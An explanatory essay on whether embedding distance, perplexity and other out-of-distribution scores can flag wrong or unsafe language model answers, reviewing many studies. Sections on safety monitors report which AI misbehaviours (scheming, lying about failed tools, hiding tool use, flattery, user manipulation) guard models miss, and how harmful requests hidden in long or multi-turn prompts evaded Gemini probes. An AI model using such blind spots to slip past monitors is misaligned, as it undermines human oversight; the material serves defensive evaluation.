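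Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested whether training on nearby text helps. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When they instead used the training texts with the most similar embeddings, none of which was a copy, accuracy barely changed. Even the closest of these texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 means identical, so this wasn't a test of very near neighbours. On two coding benchmarks, 60% to 85% of the matches with a similarity above 0.8 posed essentially the same task, while the share was close to zero among the least similar matches examined. An embedding distance may therefore be informative when it is very small but provide little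 information when it is moderate or large.

### Picking out individual wrong answers

Even when models are less accurate on rare facts on average, rarity can be a poor basis for labelling single answers as right or wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of labelling by counting how often the phrases in each question and answer occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models, excluding a small set of books. For general-knowledge questions, the counts for the question distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three datasets. Very common answers were often wrong, apparently because the model had fallen back on a stock phrase.

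Suppose that 10% of a service's answers are wrong, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.6, a cut-off that flags 10% of the right answers would catch about 18% of the wrong ones. About one flagged answer in six would be wrong, compared with one in ten overall, so the label would carry some information, but most of its warnings would appear on correct answers.

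Coverage can still help predict wrong answers when combined with the model's own confidence. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and adding the counts raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions. On a harder set it rose from 64.2% to 73.3%, but those results varied a lot between repeated runs.

Distances between hidden states do no better on their own. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* tests whether discarding the answers with the highest uncertainty scores improves the quality of those that remain. Its measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for random discarding. The reference texts came from the training portion of each of eleven datasets. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distance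 on averaged hidden states scored close to zero or below it on almost every dataset. The exception was a set of mathematics word problems, where the probability of the answer worked better than the distances.

The token-by-token version, which measures distance from the tokens of good answers, did much better once the researchers trained it on graded answers and added the answer's probability. On MMLU it scored 0.816, against 0.405 for the probability alone. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its score fell from 0.353 to 0.122 when they trained it on other datasets, below the 0.277 for the probability alone. The training on graded answers was therefore least dependable on unfamiliar tasks, where a distance label would be most useful.

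### Why reasoning loosens the link

A model may give a wrong answer about a rare fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing part. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the fact and required reliable answers to all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

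Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to approximate how common each fact is. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The model recalled rare facts with reasoning switched on about as well as it recalled popular facts with reasoning off. The same distance can go with very different failure rates depending on whether reasoning is on, and a label calibrated without reasoning would greatly exaggerate the risk of answers produced with it. Reasoning lowered the risk at each level of rarity, but rarity still helps to rank answers by risk. The gap between rare and popular facts narrowed from 21 percentage points to 12.5, while the ratio of their failure rates rose from about 2.4 to about 4.

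Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. The two questions are probably about equally close to the training text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

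Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. In models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning made every model tested more likely to answer correctly at least once in several attempts, on every dataset, and that weaker models gained the most. Distance should therefore remain most informative where the training data lacks the fact. For the strongest models, such facts now make up a small share of Wikipedia's content, though they may make up a larger share of more obscure material.

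### Repeated questions about sports leagues

In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026), Jadair also looked for a sign of missing coverage, using only what an ordinary user can observe. The experiment covered eight sports leagues, from the National Football League to the Finnish Women's Basketball League, and four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast). For the main question, Jadair asked each model for a league's total playing time, in hours, in the season that ended in 2023. Each model got this question five times per league in each of two runs, for a total of 320 questions. Another 320 simpler questions were about the winning score in a league's final game.

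The number of Google results for each league served as a rough measure of coverage. Gemini 3 Flash was highly accurate on leagues with more than about 50 million results and less accurate on the three with fewer. Its stated confidence did not reflect this difference. For example, it stated 90% confidence in an answer about the Finnish league that was almost 30% off. Across all four models, a linear fit on stated confidence explained only 2% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.02).

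A line based on the agreement between the five repeats accounted for 94%. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because accuracy and agreement are both calculated from the same five answers. Suppose the correct total is 1,000 hours and a model gives it four times but answers 700 once. The average accuracy is 94%, and Jadair's stability measure (one minus the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 86%. If the stray answer is 850 instead, the figures are 97% and 93%. A single stray answer lowers both measures roughly in proportion, whereas five identical wrong answers lower only the accuracy.

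Consistent errors of that kind appeared mainly on poorly covered leagues. For example, ChatGPT-5-mini repeatedly overestimated the number of games in the Finnish season. To find such cases, Jadair asked the simpler questions with web search switched off. R² rose to 0.995 after Jadair removed the 12 of 64 results for which the model had declined to answer the simpler question, so a refusal was a useful sign that the model lacked the background knowledge. But Gemini 3 Flash always answered questions about the period its training covered, even for leagues it consistently got wrong, so the check works only for models that decline to answer when they lack the knowledge.

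ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok also made mistakes on the best-covered league. In one answer each, they gave the total length of the games instead of the playing time. A coverage score wouldn't detect this misreading of the question.

Jadair describes the work as exploratory and meant to generate hypotheses. It covers one subject and one main question with a numerical answer. The models could search the web for that answer, so the results don't depend on training data alone.

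### Detecting unsafe answers

A distance score might also catch unsafe answers that a safety classifier has not learned to recognize. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD to test this. It measures how many examples a monitor catches from each of the seven kinds of bad behaviour that they had left out of their guard models' training data. They multiplied the distance score by a weight and added it to the guard model's score, using the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. As in their Swahili test, the reference set was the safe part of the training data and the false positive rate was 1%.

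These are the shares of unsafe conversations that monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model caught:

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
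| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 39% to 46%. Both monitors caught about 91% of the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, which is included in that average. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. Larger guard models also did better, but the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model 20 times its size.

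The gains were uneven. Both monitors missed nearly all the deception about tools and nearly all the insecure code. When a model lies about a failed tool, only a few words may be unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole text hides them. Insecure code can look ordinary line by line.

The combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged almost all of the harmless Swahili conversations. Adding only perplexity to the guard model gave a false alarm rate of 10.9% on these conversations, and average recall was still 43%. Perplexity therefore provided well over half of the improvement in recall with far fewer false alarms of this kind. The 20 Swahili examples that removed most of the Mahalanobis false alarms left average recall unchanged at 45%, so the problem was easy to fix once someone knew which harmless material was missing.

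Unsafe answers are rare in ordinary use, so here too most warnings would be false. If 1,000 of a million answers are unsafe, a monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 450 unsafe answers and 9,990 safe ones. It misses the other 550 unsafe answers, and 4.3% of its warnings are correct. A guard model alone, with 39% recall and the same false positive rate, would be correct in 3.8% of its warnings.

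If 2% of the safe answers are in a language missing from the reference set, and the monitor flags 98% of them, as it did with Swahili, false alarms rise to about 29,000 and only 1.5% of warnings are correct. Without those answers, 4.3% of warnings are correct, which is 43 times the overall rate of unsafe answers, so the score could help a reviewer decide where to look first. But for a user who sees the same warning, the answer is still almost certainly safe.

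### Turning a distance into a probability of error

The simplest way to convert a distance into a probability of error is to grade a sample of past answers, sort them into bands by distance, and report the share of wrong answers in each band. If 40 of 400 graded answers in a band are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. The estimate applies only to similar questions answered in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro would therefore need separate tables of error rates with and without reasoning, and Yauney and colleagues' forum posts would need one for each task.

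Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, proposes a more elaborate conversion. It starts with a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, or its outputs if the hidden states are unavailable. For an error label, the classifier would have two classes, "correct" and "wrong", and its training set of graded answers would serve as the reference set. The method combines three quantities:

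- Similarity, q, comes from sorting the graded answers by their closeness to the new one. It is the number of answers in a row, starting with the nearest, that the classifier got right and that belong to the class it predicts for the new answer. The count stops at the first failure.
- Distance, d, compares the new answer's nearest neighbour with those of held-out graded answers. It is near 1 if the neighbour is unusually close, and 0 if it is farther away than any in the held-out set.
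- Magnitude, z, is the classifier's ordinary score for each class.

The output for class i is

$$\text{SDM}_i=\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_{c}(2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "correct" a score of 1 and "wrong" a score of 0. Softmax, the standard conversion, turns these into a 73% probability that the answer is correct, however far the answer lies from the training data. In Schmaltz's formula, an answer with q = 8 and d = 0.9 gets 10^0.9/(10^0.9 + 1), or 89%. If the nearest graded answer doesn't match, q is 0 and the probability falls to 65%. If d is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the other two quantities are.

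These outputs can't be read as error rates until a further step compares them with results on the held-out answers, so that a stated 90% corresponds to being right about 90% of the time. This step also allows for differences between training runs. Schmaltz, who works at the company Reexpress AI, reports that the estimates are robust when inputs change.

The formula treats a large distance as a lack of evidence. The 50% at d = 0 comes only from the number of classes, and the real error rate there could be 5% or 80%. A more accurate label for such an answer would omit the percentage and state that the developer had no graded answers close enough to estimate one.

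## When does the score rank familiar and unfamiliar inputs the wrong way round?

Unfamiliar inputs sometimes get smaller distances than familiar ones, but any conversion from distance to error rate assumes they get larger ones. When this happens, the AUROC falls below 0.5, and a label would tend to mark unfamiliar inputs as familiar. Saghir studied how this happens in small language models. The score was a Mahalanobis distance on nine numbers that summarize how a message's hidden states change from layer to layer, such as how sharply they change direction and how much they vary across tokens.

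The reference sets were the same small samples of normal messages as in Saghir's TV Score test. Spam, hate speech, toxic messages and attempts to bypass safety rules again counted as OOD. The models' pretraining data probably included plenty of these kinds of messages, so the results are about distance from normal messages, not from the training data.

### Scores that mostly measure length

Abnormal messages are often longer than normal ones, so a score that rises with length can look like a good detector. Suppose four normal messages have 10, 12, 14 and 30 tokens, and three spam messages have 28, 32 and 35. A score that only counts tokens ranks the spam higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.92. But if we compare only messages of similar length, such as the normal message of 30 tokens with the spam messages of 28 and 32, the score gets one pair right and one wrong, which is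 no better than guessing.

To control for length, Saghir sorted the messages into up to ten bins by token count and drew equal numbers of normal and abnormal messages from each bin. On average, the spam messages were 2.3 times as long as the normal ones before this matching and almost the same length afterwards. The table gives the AUROC before and after matching for three scores.

| | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched | Rule-bypassing, all lengths | Rule-bypassing, matched |
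|---|---|---|---|---|
| D²HScore | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| TV Score | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Saghir's distance | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

With inputs matched by length, D²HScore lost nearly all its apparent skill, while the TV Score improved because differences in length had been lowering its results. Saghir applied both scores to inputs instead of generated answers, so the results don't show how they perform in their original use. Matching also left only 30% of the messages in the spam task, and the matched figures apply only to lengths at which both kinds of message occur.

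Input length can greatly change the AUROC of plain likelihood. In the newsgroup test by Zhang and colleagues, it was 0.008 for single sentences from film reviews but 0.755 for whole reviews.

Newer models have the same problem. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can identify questions in which the image is a source of uncertainty. Answer length alone did this with an AUROC of 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs tended to fall as they got longer.

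Answer length can also distort a test of whether a score predicts errors. If the score and the grading method both favour answers of a certain length, their results will agree for that reason alone. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that this shared bias shifts the AUROC consistently in one direction, so a larger test doesn't remove it.

Length can be a useful signal, since wrong answers from reasoning models are often longer than right ones. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results both with and without length control. For a distance label, the results without length control would show how well the score works on the unadjusted test data, and those with it would show what the score adds to a token count.

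### Informative features, reversed ranking

Matching for length didn't fix the ranking of hate speech. On about 500 held-out tweets, half of them hateful, Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features. For toxic chatbot messages, the figures were 0.457 and 0.656. The features contained useful information, but the distance score ranked the inputs slightly the wrong way round in both cases.

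Reversing the score would raise the hate speech result only to 0.556 and lower the held-out spam result from 0.742 to 0.258. The classifier did better because it learned in training which features tend to be high in hateful tweets and which tend to be low. A distance doesn't include this information, so a deviation in either direction makes an input look equally unfamiliar.

To see how a distance can do worse than chance, take a group of inputs with mean ν and covariance C, and measure its distance from a reference set with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each input's deviation from μ is the sum of two parts: its deviation from its own group's mean, z − ν, and the displacement of that mean, ν − μ. Squaring the sum gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from a group's own mean cancel out, which leaves

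$$\text{average of }D^2=\underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{displacement of the centre}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)}_{\text{spread of the group}}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The identity holds for groups of any shape, Gaussian or not.

Suppose there are ten independent coordinates, scaled so that the reference group has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each. The reference group's average squared distance from its own centre is then 10 × 1 = 10. An unfamiliar group has its centre 2 units away but a variance of only 0.4 in each coordinate. Its average squared distance from the reference centre is 2² + 10 × 0.4 = 8, so on average it looks more familiar than the reference group.

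If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC in this example is about 0.37. A cut-off that flags 5% of the familiar inputs flags only about 0.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Yet someone who knew both centres could easily tell the groups apart by position along the line between them, which gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

Unfamiliar inputs can have a lower average score than familiar ones and still score higher in most pairs. For example, three familiar inputs with squared distances of 4, 5 and 21 average 10, and three unfamiliar ones with 7, 8 and 9 average 8, but the unfamiliar input scores higher in six of the nine pairs.

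In Saghir's four tasks, however, the averages and the rankings agreed. The first three rows below give the difference in average squared distance between abnormal and normal messages in held-out data matched for length.

| | Toxic messages | Hate speech | Rule-bypassing | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due to the centre | +0.7 | +0.4 | +4.1 | +5.1 |
| Due to the spread | −2.4 | −2.1 | −1.1 | +4.3 |
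| Total | −1.7 | −1.7 | +3.0 | +9.4 |
| AUROC | 0.457 | 0.444 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| AUROC with equal spread | 0.572 | 0.545 | 0.685 | 0.636 |

The abnormal messages had the more distant centre in every task. Toxic and hateful messages were also more tightly grouped, which outweighed the displacement.

For the last row, Saghir moved the abnormal messages' features towards or away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC for toxic messages and hate speech but lowered it for spam, where the wide spread had been helping. The change for rule-bypassing was inconclusive, with only 18 messages of each kind. A live system couldn't make this correction because it requires knowing which messages are abnormal.

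Such corrections can't help everywhere. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows that the change in AUROC equals the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs whose ranking a correction fixes minus the share whose ranking it spoils. It also proves that if a correction undoes the order of even one pair of inputs, it lowers the AUROC on some combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. A developer who adjusts a score is therefore making an assumption about which kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive.

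### How common is the reversal?

Saghir repeated the test on new data with the features and the direction of the score already fixed. The AUROC was 0.467 (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487) for toxic comments from news sites and 0.435 for ironic tweets. Scoring the ironic tweets by their average distance to the ten nearest reference messages gave 0.415, so the reversal doesn't depend on fitting a single Gaussian to the reference set.

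Ten other datasets showed no clear reversal. Five had an AUROC clearly above 0.5, including 0.792 for a change of topic in encyclopedia text, and five were inconclusive. The clear reversals were therefore limited to particular contrasts, mainly toxicity and irony. Saghir didn't identify why those messages cluster more tightly.

The main model had 0.6 billion parameters. Across five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, 19 of 20 comparisons stayed on the same side of 0.5. These results don't establish whether the ranking would reverse on the same tasks in a frontier model.

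### An older result with images

Researchers had found the same problem in models that generate images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39, so the model gave a higher likelihood to images unlike any it had trained on.

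The proposed explanation was that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 training data but vary less. In one colour channel, the total variance was 49.6 for house numbers and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

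This is closely related to Saghir's result. The log-likelihood of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance, so in the ten-coordinate example the unfamiliar group's log-likelihood is higher on average by (10 − 8)/2 = 1. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis assumed that both groups had the same centre, but Saghir's measurements show that a tight group can look familiar even when its centre has moved.

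When a distribution has many dimensions, inputs near its centre can also be atypical. With one Gaussian coordinate, 68% of inputs lie within one standard deviation of the centre. With ten, only about 0.02% do, because an input must be close to average on all ten coordinates at once. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed checking whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so that unusually high ones also count as suspicious.

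*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) adds that a region can have very high density but hold almost no probability if it is thin enough. The paper's detector therefore combines likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data vary around each input.

A two-sided test wouldn't help with single answers in the ten-coordinate example, because reference inputs have squared distances of 10 ± 4.5, which makes a value of 8 ordinary. When Saghir scored messages by how typical their distance was, the result for toxic news comments rose only from 0.468 to 0.502, and the result for spam fell from 0.831 to 0.691.

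The same geometry makes "interpolation" hard to define. In a ten-dimensional ball, 65% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, and in 100 dimensions almost all of it does. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this to explain why new points rarely fall inside the convex hull of old ones. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the hull test becomes useless when coordinates outnumber examples.

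Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion that networks always extrapolate. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test examples lay inside the convex hull of the training examples, so whether an answer counts as interpolation can depend on the layer examined. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that other measures of closeness to the training set tracked accuracy better than the hull did.

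### Do OOD detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common source. A detector is meant to identify inputs from a different distribution, but feature distance measures only whether an input's features are unusual. In their image experiments, the features sometimes didn't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs at all. In other cases they did, but the distance also included many irrelevant directions in feature space. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

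Modelling the reference data more accurately doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the true centre gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Distance from a false centre far to the left gives 0.92, because only inputs on the right then score as unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the false centre would give 0.08. The best score depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which can't be determined from the reference set.

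Some apparent failures occur because the "unfamiliar" inputs were in the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents when memos were the "unfamiliar" class. Memos were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference set, so it was correct to rate them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But the corrected tests also supported Li and colleagues' argument. On hardware newsgroup posts, a classifier trained with labels reached 0.88, while the best of three detectors without labels reached 0.60.

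*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but proves that detection is learnable when a minimum distance separates them. A better representation can also help. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* rescales the length of each feature vector by an amount chosen using only familiar images, which usually improved detection. A fixed version of such rescaling raised Saghir's result for toxic news comments from 0.467 to 0.521, still not clearly better than chance.

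Another reply is to change what the score should detect. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that "out-of-distribution" is too ambiguous to test. If someone gradually blurs a photograph, there is no obvious point at which it leaves the distribution. The paper proposes checking instead whether an input is outside the model's scope, the range in which the model works. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) similarly offers a definition based on inputs to which a model can't, or shouldn't, generalize. Both definitions are closer to what a user wants to know, but testing them requires graded answers.

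The objection is strongest against the wording of a label on language model answers. A distance score can accurately show that an input's features are unusual for a stated reference set, but not that the input is new to the model. Saghir's toxic messages show that the score may not even establish that the input is unlike the reference set in the way the developer meant.

### What to check before showing a score

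Researchers have to fix the direction of the score before testing. If they reverse a score whenever its AUROC falls below 0.5, the reported AUROC can never be worse than chance. A useless score tested on 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar inputs would then average about 0.55 instead of 0.5. Developers can choose the direction with a separate set of labelled examples, but they should say so, because the score then depends on the kinds of unfamiliar input in that set.

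The tests should compare inputs of similar length, especially because conversations grow longer with each turn. Developers should also make sure that the "unfamiliar" test texts, unlike the memos, aren't in the reference set.

Testing a score on one kind of unfamiliar input isn't enough. In Saghir's length-matched comparisons, distance to the nearest reference texts had an AUROC of 0.925 for spam and 0.336 for toxic messages, while perplexity had 0.298 for spam and 0.591 for toxic messages. A developer who tested only on spam would choose the distance score and then rank toxic messages backwards. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes changes in meaning from changes in background features, and notes that likelihood responds to both even when only one matters. Reasonable tests would include new topics, new styles, new tasks and harmless but unfamiliar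 material, such as Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations.

Finally, features, layers and cut-offs must be chosen without using the labels in the final test. Saghir's figures show how much such choices can inflate a score. The nine features came from a search through 21 candidates that used labels from the development data and allowed the score's direction to differ between tasks. Measured that way, the average AUROC over the four tasks was 0.721. With the direction fixed, it was 0.628 on the same data and 0.575 on held-out messages.

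## Why does a score fitted on fixed inputs change meaning in a live conversation?

A score can pass all these checks and still mislead in live use, because the checks use isolated inputs. Suppose a user asks, in about 50 tokens, which wire gauge a new 20-amp circuit needs. The developer's scorer averages the hidden states of those tokens and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to a reference set of 40,000 short questions. The cut-off is the distance that 1% of the reference questions exceed.

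Suppose the user asks the same question after 30 turns about turning a garage into a pottery studio. The assistant has retrieved the manual for an imported kiln, and a tool has returned a table of cable prices. The service joins all of this to the question, making an input of 100,000 tokens. If the scorer averages over the whole input, most of the average comes from the manual. The mean, covariance and cut-off still come from short questions, so the developer no longer knows how many ordinary inputs of this kind will exceed the cut-off.

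Even the order of the text matters, because a token's hidden state depends only on the tokens before it. Placing the manual before the user's question changes the question's hidden states, but retrieving it after the question does not.

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tests three models on a yes/no question, both alone and as the last turn of conversations with 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The single-question tests missed weaknesses that depended on the length and type of conversation. The study examined the models' answers, but a developer could look for changes in a distance score by recording it at the same points.

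### Context makes unfamiliar words predictable

The surprise of a word, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose the kiln manual calls the temperature controller a "florvane", a name that appears nowhere in the training data. In a question with no context, the model might give the word a probability of 0.0000001, which is about 23 bits of surprise. Once the manual's definition is in the context, the probability might be 0.3, which is about 1.7 bits.

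If the question has 20 tokens and the rest of it contributes 57 bits, the average falls from 4.0 bits per token to 2.9. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to that average, falls from 16 to 7.7. The question now looks much more familiar, although the training data still contains nothing about florvanes. A likelihood ratio probably wouldn't help, because the manual makes the word predictable for both models.

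A word can become less surprising just because it appeared earlier in the prompt, even if the context doesn't explain it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) placed a single random word, such as "Promotion", before questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. Such words normally had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 of being the next word of the answer. Putting one in the prompt could raise that probability 10 to 100 times, which removes 3.3 to 6.6 bits of surprise. The effect occurred in all five models tested, and false statements in the context had a stronger effect than true ones.

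*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports the same effect for whole sentences across 26 models. In one test, the prompt stated that Paris is part of France and then asked which country Tokyo is in. Liu and Chu measured the probability the model assigned to the sentence about Paris as its reply. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including such a sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as probable on average, which reduced the sentence's perplexity to about 13% of its earlier value. The effect was weaker in larger models but still strong. For statements of opinion, the factor was about 50 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 28 in one with 32 billion parameters.

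False sentences also became more probable, while the models' answers got worse. After a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France", the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 55.3%. A perplexity label could therefore mark an answer as more familiar because it repeats an error from the conversation.

### A short request disappears in the average

A user's 50-token request makes up 0.05% of a 100,000-token context. If the request lies 40 standard deviations from the reference centre in some direction, and everything else lies at the centre, the average of the whole input is only 0.02 standard deviations away. Perplexity is diluted in the same way. If the request averages 10 bits per token and the rest averages 2, the whole input averages 2.004.

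Averaging also makes long inputs more alike, because unusual tokens tend to cancel out. This can reverse the ranking, as tight clustering did in Saghir's tests. In the earlier example with ten coordinates, the reference group had an average squared distance of 10. If long conversations had a centre 2 units away and a variance of only 0.1 in each coordinate, their average squared distance would be 5, so they would look more familiar than the reference questions. If their centre were 5 units away, the average would be 26 and nearly all of them would look unfamiliar. The developer can't tell which will happen without measuring real conversations.

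*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that combining token vectors into one embedding pushes the embeddings of different texts closer together. It finds that changes of topic within a text predict severe crowding better than length does. A conversation that moves from floor plans to a kiln manual to a price table may therefore be especially prone to this crowding.

Google DeepMind encountered the dilution problem while preparing activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Except in one comparison, the training data contained no long inputs. The researchers then hid harmful requests at the start, near the end or at the very end of prompts filled with computer code. The harmless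 long prompts for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Learned weights, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
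| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack. Learned weights helped little, probably because the many ordinary tokens together outweigh the few important ones. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens, 50 tokens with 148 times the weight each contribute less than 1% of the total. AP-OOD also averages tokens with learned weights, so it may have the same weakness.

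Two changes fixed most of the problem. The first was training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The second was computing a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and using only the highest result. This worked almost as well with short training inputs, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

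A distance score could use the highest-scoring window in the same way, but a longer input has more chances to produce a high value by accident. If each window independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the cut-off, an ordinary input with 1,000 windows has a 1% chance of a false alarm. With 100,000 windows, the chance is 63%. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real increase would be smaller, but the cut-off would still have to depend on length.

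Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect. Their harmful purpose emerges over several turns, so it may not appear in any single ten-token window. The chosen probe missed 26.3% of these attacks and flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, even though its training data included multi-turn examples.

### When the answer comes from a retrieved document

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. If the kiln went on sale last month, a question about its wiring is far from the training data, but the answer may be on page 12 of the manual. The distance score describes what the model learned in training, but the answer depends mostly on whether the retrieved page is relevant and correct. The same would apply to the web searches in Jadair's sports experiment.

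*URAG* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions without retrieval and with seven retrieval methods, and shows how much retrieval can change accuracy.

| Test set | No retrieval | Worst retrieval method | Best retrieval method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA (code) | 21% | 21% | 82% |
| SciFact (research) | 45% | 42% | 72% |
| DialFact (general text) | 47% | 35% | 72% |
| ODEX (code) | 88% | 28% | 86% |

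The training data was the same in every column, so distance from it can't explain the differences along a row. On ODEX, every retrieval method lowered accuracy. A table of error rates by distance, made without retrieval, would greatly overstate errors on LCA and understate them on ODEX once retrieval is added.

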